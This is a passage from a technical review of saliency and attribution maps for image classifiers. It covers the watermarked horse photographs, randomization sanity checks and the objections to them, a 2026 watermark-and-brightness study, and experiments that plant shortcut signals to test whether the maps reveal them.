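A map that highlights a suppressor is still correct about the model. Some maps may look much the same whatever the model has learned, which is a more basic fault because such maps can't show whether the model relies on a confounder. Researchers have raised this concern even about the best-known success of attribution maps, the discovery that a classifier recognised horses by a watermark on the photographs.

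### The watermark on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network that had already been trained on a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older model that summarises small patches of a picture statistically and passes the summary to a linear model. The two models recognised horses about equally well, with average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks horse pictures above others) of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model.

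Layer-wise relevance propagation produced very different maps for the network and the Fisher vector classifier. For a picture of a horse and rider, the network's map marked both, while the Fisher vector classifier's map was brightest at a small copyright watermark in the bottom left corner. The researchers then looked through the collection and found similar watermarks, which nobody had noticed in years of use, on about a fifth of the horse pictures.

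When the researchers removed the watermark, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) concludes from this case that a map can, in extreme cases, expose such a fault from a single test image. That is true only if the map highlights the watermark because the classifier relies on it. If the method highlights every watermark, the map for a sound classifier would have looked similar.

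### Random weights and random labels

A direct way to test whether a map depends on the model is to ruin the model and see whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One test replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down until no trained weights were left. They ran it on a large network for photographs, which took 17 steps, and on smaller networks for pictures of handwritten digits and clothes.

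The other test used a new network trained on the same pictures with their labels shuffled. This network memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. If a method produces the same maps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, its maps cannot explain the relation between pictures and labels.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same when the weights were randomized, and after training on shuffled labels they still marked most of the digit. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together, also failed. In a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays, the guided backpropagation maps for the trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

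In integrated gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, and the correlation between signed scores fell to zero. Many researchers display only absolute scores, so their maps omit the signs, which depended most clearly on the trained weights.

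According to Adebayo and colleagues, one reason a random network can produce a sensible-looking map is that some methods, including integrated gradients, multiply a gradient by the pixel values or something close to them. If the picture is a white digit on a black background, the product is zero everywhere except on the digit, whatever the gradient is.

The other reason is convolution itself. Suppose that a network slides one random 3-by-3 filter $w$ over the picture, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest to get a score $s$. Away from the picture's border, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

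$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{u,v\,\in\,\{-1,0,1\}} w_{uv}\,a_{i+u,\,j+v}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the picture all the $a$ values are equal, so all the pixels receive the same gradient. At an edge some of the $a$ values switch, and the gradient changes. The map therefore traces the edges even though the filter has learned nothing.

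Some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation, looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, because a viewer who sees the outline of a bird on a map can easily assume the outline is why the network answered "bird".

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same weakness in several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. One version passes only positive contributions down from each layer, so each step multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Repeated multiplication by such matrices makes different sets of scores more alike, so after enough layers almost any starting scores produce the same map. The output layer, which decides the class, can then change only the map's overall strength. For a network trained on photographs, the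 maps explaining "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same picture were nearly identical.

The proof covers only the version without negative contributions, but in experiments the common version, which counts positive contributions twice and subtracts negative ones once, behaved similarly. Sixt and colleagues also found that deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation that discards negative signals during the backward pass, ignored the later layers. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation does not have this problem. In simple networks, its output equals the gradient multiplied by the pixel value.

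### Objections to the randomization tests

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the random-weight test is itself confounded. In their causal graph, the task affects both the model, because the network is trained on that task, and the image, because the test images come from the dataset for that task. The model and the image both affect the map. The model and the map are therefore also connected by a back-door path through the task and the image.

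Handwritten digits show why this might matter. The digit is the only thing in the picture, so a trained network's saliency map should highlight it. The map for a random network that responds to edges will highlight it too. The two maps then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the model. Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging the test over several tasks, including artificial ones in which a trained network should respond to different things than a random one.

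In one of these tasks they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. For a whole digit, the trained network's guided backpropagation map was clearly different from a random network's. In another task they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy, and each network's maps marked the object it was trained to classify.

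They also placed two photographs side by side, one from each of two groups of five classes, such as an espresso next to a baboon. The correct label was always the class of the photograph from the first group, in this case espresso. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for this network, but marked both photographs for a random network and for one that had not learned this task. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the test on each of these tasks.

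These results show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but "confounded" may be the wrong word for the original test. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of the same picture, so differences between pictures could not have confounded the comparison. The better criticism is that the outcome depends on the task, which is how Chaszczewicz (2023) reads the reply in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*. A failed test shows that a method produces plausible maps from an untrained network in some tasks, not that it ignores the weights in general.

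The evidence in the reply is also limited to example maps that readers have to judge by eye. A bone-age X-ray, like a digit image, shows one main object on a plain background, so the original warning still applies to it. A chest X-ray with a lead marker is more like the paired photographs, so guided backpropagation might do better there at separating a network that uses the marker from one that doesn't.

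The way researchers compare maps can also distort the test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) examined the structural similarity index, a measure used in 2018 that depends partly on the covariance between small patches of the two maps. Two unrelated patterns of random dots have a covariance of zero and count as very different, so a method that drew random dots would get an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain some of their success. The mathematical point holds even though several of these critics had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which does poorly in such tests.

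Binder and colleagues add that randomizing only the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, nothing above them can respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the randomization. This is a good reason to expect some similarity after partial randomization, but it doesn't explain why guided backpropagation maps looked the same when every layer was random.

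When Binder and colleagues replaced patches of pictures with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation predicted the effect on the output better than plain gradients or integrated gradients did. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory of how such methods can do well in such tests and still be insensitive to random weights. A simpler explanation could also reconcile the two results. Trained networks often depend on the outlines of objects, so a method that marks outlines in every picture may predict the effect of occlusion quite well. That method would still be little help in distinguishing a network that relies on a watermark from one that does not use it.

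### A watermark on cats and dogs

Unlike these experiments, *Feature salience*, the 2026 study by Benedict Clark, Marta Oliveira, Rick Wilming and Stefan Haufe, gave the network a confounder. It used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, some with a watermark, a pale, translucent logo with some text, over the upper part of the picture. In the confounded version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced version half of each had it, and in the third version none did.

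The researchers trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five data splits and five random initializations, and tested each network on all three versions. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Training data | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | Test data without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

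The networks trained on confounded data clearly used the watermark. The watermark alone would give an AUROC of 0.80 on confounded pictures and 0.5 on balanced ones. Performance fell most on balanced data, where the watermark pushes the network's output for some cats toward "dog" and its absence pushes the output for some dogs toward "cat". When no picture has the watermark, it can't disturb the ranking this way.

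If maps show what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out most in the maps of the confounded networks. To check this, the researchers made two copies of each of 1,440 test pictures, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods: integrated gradients, deconvolution, Gradient SHAP, and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Gradient SHAP averages gradients between a baseline and the picture, much as integrated gradients does. LRP-ε follows the basic sharing rule with a small stabilising term, and LRP-αβ counts positive contributions twice.

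The researchers took the absolute value of each score, then divided the average inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. A ratio of 1 means that the two averages are equal. The next table gives this ratio for watermarked pictures, averaged over cats and dogs.

| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
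| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge detector (uses no network) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The watermarked area received roughly twice its share in all three settings, and the networks trained without watermarks gave it the most. In copies without a watermark, the ratio for the same area was between 1.0 and 1.2. Across all the networks, the presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variance in this ratio, while the type of training (confounded or balanced) explained only 2 to 3%. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied from picture to picture. The researchers concluded that the maps mainly reflect salience, meaning low-level properties of the picture such as brightness and contrast.

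The figure of 2 to 3% understates the influence of training. It pools pictures with and without the watermark, and the watermark causes so much variation that other factors can explain only a small share of the total. For the watermarked pictures alone, a rough estimate from the published averages and standard errors is that whether training was confounded or balanced explains about 10 to 20% of the variance, with LRP-αβ at the upper end. This influence is still weak in practice, because someone with only one network and one map could not interpret the difference between a ratio of 1.8 and one of 1.7.

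The high scores from networks that had never seen a watermark may not count against the maps, because the AUROC table shows that the watermark affected these networks' output. Their AUROC was 0.90 on pictures without watermarks and 0.85 on confounded ones. Since most of the watermarked pictures in the confounded data were dogs, the watermark seems to have pushed the output towards "cat". A network can react strongly to something unfamiliar, and a faithful map should then show it.

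The balanced networks provide better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. Their AUROC was almost the same on all three kinds of test data, so the watermark had little effect on how they ranked the pictures. Yet their maps highlighted it nearly as much as the confounded networks' maps did. Another possible explanation is that the balanced networks use the watermark as a suppressor. The study reports only AUROC for each kind of test data. A more direct check would add the watermark to one picture at a time, measure how much the output changes, and compare that change with the map.

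### Bright pixels and the choice of baseline

The same study tested the effect of overall picture brightness, using 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. The researchers gave the network each pixel's hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. Networks trained on the confounded version relied heavily on the brightness difference, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 on confounded data to 0.64 on balanced data.

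This time the researchers measured how much of the attribution went to lightness compared with the average of the three numbers. For four of the five methods, lightness received relatively more in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. Deconvolution, the fifth, behaved as one would want from a method that shows what a network has learned. With balanced or unaltered training data, brightening and darkening made no noticeable difference to its scores, and with confounded training data it gave lightness more weight in both brightened and darkened pictures.

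The researchers also reversed the coding of the cat and dog pictures, so that 0 stood for the lightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures looked the same, and newly trained networks performed about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less attribution when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra weight.

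The formula for integrated gradients suggests a simple explanation for this reversal. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) notes that multiplying by the distance from the baseline gives more weight to values far from it. The default baseline is zero, which means black under ordinary coding but white under reversed coding. Visual prominence can't easily explain the reversal, because the watermark is just as easy to see under either coding.

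For a linear model with weight $w_i$ on pixel $x_i$, the size of the attribution is $|w_i|\,x_i$. Under reversed coding, the pixel's value becomes $1 - x_i$, and the model needs the weight $-w_i$ to respond to the same picture as before. The size of the attribution is then $|w_i|\,(1-x_i)$, so the attribution of a pale pixel with a value of 0.9 drops from $0.9\,|w_i|$ to $0.1\,|w_i|$. Multiplying by the pixel value could by itself produce the colour effect in the cat and dog experiment. It could also explain much of the lightness result, because darkening a picture brings its lightness values closer to zero.

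Dark skin lesions present the same problem as the dark ventricles on a brain scan. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that a black baseline gives a dark lesion almost no importance, even though dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended black for photographs of objects because a black picture contains no object, but they noted that a picture of random noise contains none either. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* observes that any constant baseline makes pixels of its own colour unimportant. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) therefore treats the baseline as a setting that users must choose, with assumptions built into each choice.

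The baseline also makes three of the methods nearly equivalent, so their agreement adds little evidence. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals the gradient multiplied by the input in networks whose output grows in proportion to the input. LRP-ε gives the same product in ReLU networks without constant terms. The cat and dog networks probably don't meet these conditions exactly, but the averages for integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε differed by little more than 0.1 in any setting.

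Sixt and colleagues had already found that the two remaining methods, deconvolution and LRP-αβ, are insensitive to a network's later layers. Neither shows the colour reversal, so the baseline can't explain every result. The extra weight they put on the watermark may have more to do with edges, as the researchers suggest.

The researchers did not try plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or occlusion. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM had passed both tests in 2018, and neither multiplies its result by the pixel values. Occlusion measures how the output changes when part of the image is covered, so it should give the watermark a low score if covering the watermark makes no difference to a balanced network's output. The evidence covers five methods at their default settings on one type of convolutional network, which is too narrow to support the conclusion that salience drives explanations in general.

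Discarding the signs may also have hidden a difference between the networks. The watermark is evidence for "dog" in a confounded network but seems to favour "cat" in one that has never seen it. Signed scores might have distinguished the two, and in the 2018 tests the signs were the part of integrated gradients that changed most with the weights.

### The horse case after the 2026 study

*Feature salience* suggests that the Fisher vector classifier's map of the horse picture may have highlighted the watermark because it was easy to see, and that people then credited the map with finding the confounder. This doubt is reasonable if we consider that map alone. But the original study also had a map of the same picture for the neural network, made with the same LRP-αβ settings as in the cat and dog experiment, and that map did not highlight the watermark. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the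 watermark, the network's map stayed the same, while the bright spot on the Fisher vector classifier's map disappeared.

The Fisher vector classifier needed different propagation rules, so this comparison varied both the model and the method and cannot isolate the effect of the model. Still, when an image has a visible watermark, the map evidently does not always highlight it.

Another result from the horse study fits poorly with an explanation based on edges. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the neural network's maps for aeroplanes by similarity, and one group emphasised the padding added to make the photographs square. The padding mostly repeated plain blue sky, which has almost no visible structure, so an edge detector would have left it nearly blank. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. These results do not rule out an influence of pixel values on the maps,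 because plain sky can be bright.

The evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the watermark comes from the edited pictures, so it does not depend on how one interprets the map. The claim that a single map can expose such a fault is harder to defend, because in the cat and dog experiment all five methods highlighted the watermark under ordinary colour coding, even for networks that had learned nothing about it.

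## Can maps reveal a shortcut nobody has named? Experiments with planted signals

The researchers who put watermarks on cats and dogs knew where to look on the maps, but a developer who takes over a finished X-ray network may not know whether it has learned a shortcut, or which one. Several groups have imitated this situation by planting a signal in training images, making sure that a network relies on it, and checking whether the maps reveal it. Their conclusions appear to conflict. One group found maps ineffective for detecting a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect, another replied that the maps contain plenty of evidence of it, and a third recommended two methods as reliable.

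### Making a network rely on a planted signal

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone age, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and to distinguish ten dog breeds. They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a tag with a hospital's initials, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. In the hand X-rays, that class was the stage before puberty.

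To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they calculated its spurious score:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x^{+}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class that the network predicts for image $x$, $x^{+}$ is the same image with the signal added, and $j$ is the class that carried the signal in training. A score of 0.9 means adding the signal switches 90% of the other images to that class. The researchers counted a network as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. These limits exclude networks that rely only partly on a signal, which may be common in practice. The score also can't be used to find an unknown shortcut, because calculating it requires knowing the signal.

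Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, forced networks to use a planted signal. They took photographs of two bird species and replaced the labels with random ones, so that nothing about the birds could predict the label better than chance. They then altered every image in one of the two new classes by adding a watermark or by changing the blur, brightness, hue or noise in part of the picture. Of their 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, which they could do only by using the alteration.

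This precaution addresses a problem in an earlier study, which gave dogs and birds different backgrounds and assumed that a correct map would mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images could classify them from the animal alone, the background alone or both. The same objection applies, less strongly, to the hospital tag. A network with a high spurious score may also use the bones when it assesses a hand from the tagged class, and a map that marked both would then be correct.

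### Tags, lines and other visible marks

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with the structural similarity index, whose weaknesses Binder and colleagues examined. Identical maps score 1. The researchers read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They used the index in three measures:

- The known-signal measure compares a reliant network's map for an image that contains the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
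- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps of a reliant and a normal network for images without the signal. A high value is bad, because someone who looks only at ordinary images would notice nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure compares the maps of the two networks for images with the signal. A high value is bad here too, because the maps look alike whether or not the network relies on the signal. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map.

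The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network and ideal map (known signal) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network and ideal map (false alarm, variant) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and normal network, images with tag (false alarm) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
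| Reliant and normal network, images without tag (cause for concern) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods marked the tag when the network relied on it, guided backpropagation most clearly. But the maps of normal networks also moderately resembled the ideal map. For the dog photographs, plain gradient maps matched the ideal map slightly better for normal networks (0.76) than for reliant ones (0.71). A highlighted tag on a single map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it, which is consistent with the false alarms in *Feature salience*. Some of these alarms may be correct, as with the unfamiliar watermark in that study, because a spurious score below 0.1 doesn't rule out a smaller effect on the network's output.

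Maps can also wrongly suggest that a network ignores a shortcut if developers train it to produce maps that look right. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found that such training raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points once the planted shortcut no longer predicted the label.

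Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) were more optimistic about saliency maps in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive training images. The test images contained the same confounder in the same proportion, so performance could not reveal that a network relied on it. The AUROC rose with the proportion and was almost perfect at 100%.

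They scored each method only on images for which adding the confounder reversed the prediction. Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the confounder's pixels that fall within the top 10% of the map. They also measured the correlation between the maps with and without the confounder, since a map should change when the prediction does.

SHAP did best among the methods that explain an existing network. It estimates Shapley values, here for patches of the image rather than single pixels. It found tags extremely well but struggled with the bright lines, probably because the lines, unlike the small tags, are too long to fit inside one patch. Attri-Net had the most balanced results and was the only method that marked the lines in a way people could interpret. It is itself a classifier that generates a map for each disease and applies logistic regression to the map to reach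 a diagnosis. Its maps show what Attri-Net has learned, so a hospital could not use them to inspect a network it already owns.

Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training images had contained the confounder. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure, and the 2018 randomization tests lend some support to that view. However, Sun and colleagues scored only images on which adding the confounder reversed the prediction. On those images, the confounder affected the predictions even of a network that had never seen it in training, so the ideal sensitivity for such a network is not 0, although they assume it is.

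### Blur, brightness and hue

In the hand X-rays with a planted blur, the known-signal measure was only 0.13 to 0.21, although these networks also had spurious scores above 0.85. The ideal map may be part of the problem because it marks the whole background. Blurring a plain background changes almost nothing, so a network would have to detect the blur in the few places that had detail to soften. This can't be the whole explanation, because dog photographs usually have more detailed backgrounds and the measure still reached only 0.29 to 0.35 for them. Even a perfect map would not show whether the network used the background's sharpness, its brightness or an object in it.

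Zhou and colleagues tested more of these subtle changes. Since only the altered region $F$ helps to predict their random labels, they expected nearly all of the attribution to fall there:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%} = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|} \approx 1$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. None of the five methods (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close. SHAP was the best, with an average of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image. A pixel inside the region thus received about three times as much attribution as one outside, which is a useful hint, but its performance depended heavily on the type of alteration.

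The researchers also tracked the maps during training. As a network's accuracy on these images rises, its reliance on the alteration must rise too, but only SHAP's maps of watermarks showed this consistently. When the researchers varied how visible the alterations were, such as by changing the size of a watermark's text, SHAP marked the more visible watermarks more strongly, although people most need maps for signals they can't easily see. The other combinations of method and alteration showed no consistent trend.

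In a further test, each image kept its original label with probability $r$, so that the birds became partly informative again. Suppose that a network is almost always right. If the alteration comes first, it raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. If the birds come first, they raise accuracy to $r$ at most, and the alteration adds at least $1-r$. A Shapley value averages the two orders, so the alteration's share of the total gain is at least

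$$\frac{\tfrac12\,[\,0.5 + (1-r)\,]}{0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

For $r = 0.8$ this is 70%. As expected, SHAP's attribution to the watermark fell as $r$ rose, but its attribution to the other alterations did not show this trend, even though the method is meant to estimate Shapley values.

Expecting nearly 100% in the main experiment may be too strict for brightness and hue. To detect that one part of a photograph is unusually bright, a network may compare it with the rest of the photograph. The rest then acts as a suppressor, which a faithful map should mark. This objection hardly applies to watermarks, which a network can recognise without using the rest of the photograph.

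### Images that do not contain the signal

Someone who doesn't suspect a tag may never examine an image that has one. The cause-for-concern measure imitates this situation, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded from it that the maps give no warning. Yet three of the four methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39 on hand X-rays, which is weak similarity on their own scale, so the maps of reliant and normal networks evidently differed. To know whether the tag caused the difference, one would need to compare it with the difference between two normal networks. If two normal networks also score about 0.37, the result is no evidence of an effect of the tag, but if they score 0.8, the maps of ordinary images do contain a warning.

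Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, included a baseline of this kind. They trained 12 normal networks on the same large photograph collection from different random starting points. They trained four other networks with the number of the correct class printed in the corner of 10, 30, 50 or 100% of the images. For each of 50 ordinary photographs, they calculated

$$A = \frac{\text{average distance from the suspect's map to the 12 normal maps}}{\text{average distance between the normal maps}}$$

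with a distance designed to match how different two images look to people. They flagged a suspect if its average score was higher than that of every normal network. Integrated gradients flagged all four suspects, guided backpropagation two and Grad-CAM one. The network that had seen a number on every image was easy to catch without maps, because its accuracy on ordinary photographs had dropped, but the others had nearly normal accuracy.

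Maps of ordinary images can therefore signal that something may be wrong with a network, at least with integrated gradients, but they don't identify the fault. The test would probably also flag a thirteenth normal network about one time in thirteen. In the same test, no method flagged a network trained on photographs with blurred faces, or any of the three networks whose training data lacked one class.

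In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly to the 2022 experiments. They objected that the three measures are hard to interpret and can't be used to compare maps with other types of explanation. To demonstrate this, they made up maps for a task in which a network distinguishes hearts from ovals and a stripe is the planted signal. On the known-signal measure, an ideal map scored 1.000 and a map of random noise scored 0.965.

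The usual formula for structural similarity suggests how noise can score so well. For two maps $a$ and $b$ whose average is zero, it reduces to

$$\frac{2\sigma_{ab} + C}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero. If each variance is 100 times $C$, the score is 0.005, but if each is 500 times smaller than $C$, the score is 0.996. The result thus depends on the scale of the numbers in the maps.

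Cardozo and colleagues report a similarity of 0.996 between random maps, whereas Adebayo and colleagues found less than 0.00023 between two random images. Scale probably explains the difference. The figure of 0.965 shows that a similarity score needs a reference value from maps known to contain no information, but given this difference, it does not prove that the original results were meaningless.

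### Explainer Divergence Scores

As an alternative, Cardozo and colleagues used a second network to evaluate the maps. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then used maps from 70 networks of each kind to train a classifier to predict, from a map alone, whether the network that produced it relied on the signal. The classifier's accuracy on maps from the remaining 60 networks is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is chance.

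The idea comes from information theory. The best possible classifier has an average error of $1 - D_{JS}$ bits, where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the maps of both kinds of network have the same distribution and 1 when the distributions never overlap. The classifiers were seldom good enough for this relation to hold, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

The table gives the scores for the invented maps and for integrated gradients on dSprites, a dataset of simple flat shapes. The "signal class" is the class that carried the signal in training.

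| Maps | All images | Signal class, signal present | Signal class, signal absent | Other classes, signal absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal maps (invented), stripe | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Random noise (invented) | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients, square | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients, stripe | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients, noise | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

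The random maps now score at chance, as they should. The ideal maps score below 1 because they are the same for both kinds of network when an image from another class has no stripe. In that column the real maps did better than the ideal ones. On 3dshapes, a dataset of computer-generated solid objects, the classifier was right on at least 98% of such images for every signal, although nothing in the maps would lead a person to suspect a shortcut.

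An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose each map has 64 by 64 pixels with independent random noise, and every pixel is higher by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation in maps from reliant networks. Nobody could see this difference. But averaging the 4,096 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of 64, so the shift is 6.4 times as large as the remaining noise. A classifier that only compares the average with a threshold halfway between the two groups would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Real maps could differ in more complicated ways, such as slightly weaker attribution along edges.

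This information may come from side effects of the planted signal rather than the signal itself. The two groups of networks were trained on different images, and a shortcut makes one class easier to learn, which may alter the network's other features or its confidence. The classifier can use any of these side effects. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that a shortcut may change how a network processes unrelated classes. Their score therefore shows that maps contain evidence of how a network was trained, but a developer could not learn from the score that the problem was a stripe.

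The method also needs many networks whose reliance is known. Researchers must think of stripes before they can train 100 networks that rely on a stripe, so the signal is unknown only in the sense that the examined image may not contain it. To imitate the developer's problem more closely, researchers could train the classifier on networks that rely on squares and noise, and test it on networks that rely on stripes.

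### Why the studies disagree

The two groups reached conflicting conclusions largely because they asked different questions. Sun and colleagues looked only at images where the confounder was present and had led the model to a right or wrong answer, and they checked a region they had marked in advance. Adebayo and colleagues also got fairly good results when they asked this question about a visible tag. Their pessimism comes mainly from false alarms, blur and images without the signal. They also asked 200 people to judge networks, and that task is more like looking for something unusual in such images than like checking a marked region.

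The same map can score well on one measure and poorly on another. Suppose that a tag covers 1% of an image and that its pixels have 20 times the average score. The whole tag falls within the top 10% of the map, so its confounder sensitivity is 1, the best possible. But the tag receives only 20% of the total attribution, which is a poor result by the standard of Zhou and colleagues. A reader would probably notice the tag, so confounder sensitivity is a better guide to whether the map helps someone find it. The tag's share of attribution also accounts for distraction from the other areas that the map highlights.

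Results also depend on the choice of method. The 2022 experiments used four methods, all gradient-based, and did not include SHAP or Attri-Net. Sun and colleagues also found that gradient-based methods did less well. SHAP succeeded with tags but had trouble with lines and with several of the alterations to the bird photographs, so its success with tags doesn't justify recommending it in general. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to try their chosen method first on networks that must use a known feature. This shows whether the method can detect the kinds of signal tested, but not whether it can detect kinds that nobody thought to include.

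### Attribution to training pixels

When a test image lacks the planted signal, its saliency map may have nothing to highlight. Zhou and colleagues found that maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even when the absence was the reason for the prediction. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the sheep pictures. The network often mistook sheep without a square for cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep, which did not reveal that the missing square was the cause. A feature that detects red squares is inactive when there is no square, so it adds nothing to a Grad-CAM map.

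Their alternative looks for the cause in the training images:

1. Calculate the gradient of the test image's error with respect to the network's weights. This shows which changes to the weights would affect the error.
2. Do the same for each training image, and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A positive value means that further training on that image would reduce the test image's error, and a negative value means that it would increase it.
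3. Choose the most influential training images and calculate how much each of their pixels affects the cosine.

With $L$ for the error and $\theta$ for the weights, the influence $S$ of a training image and the map $M_i$ of its pixels are

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}},\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big), \qquad M_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i^{\text{train}}}$$

For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square. The paper shows the map for one of these images, and it is brightest on the square, so a developer could notice the square without having suspected a patch. Adebayo and colleagues had tested rankings of influential training images without such maps, and advised users to choose a test image that contains the suspected signal. The sheep example suggests that maps of the training pixels can sometimes remove the need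 to suspect a signal in advance.

The evidence for the shortcut comes from the map rather than the ranking. The researchers added the red square to the sheep pictures as a group, so an influential sheep picture would probably contain it anyway. A useful comparison would be a network trained with red squares on both sheep and cow pictures. If its maps also marked the square, the cause might be the square's striking colour rather than the shortcut.

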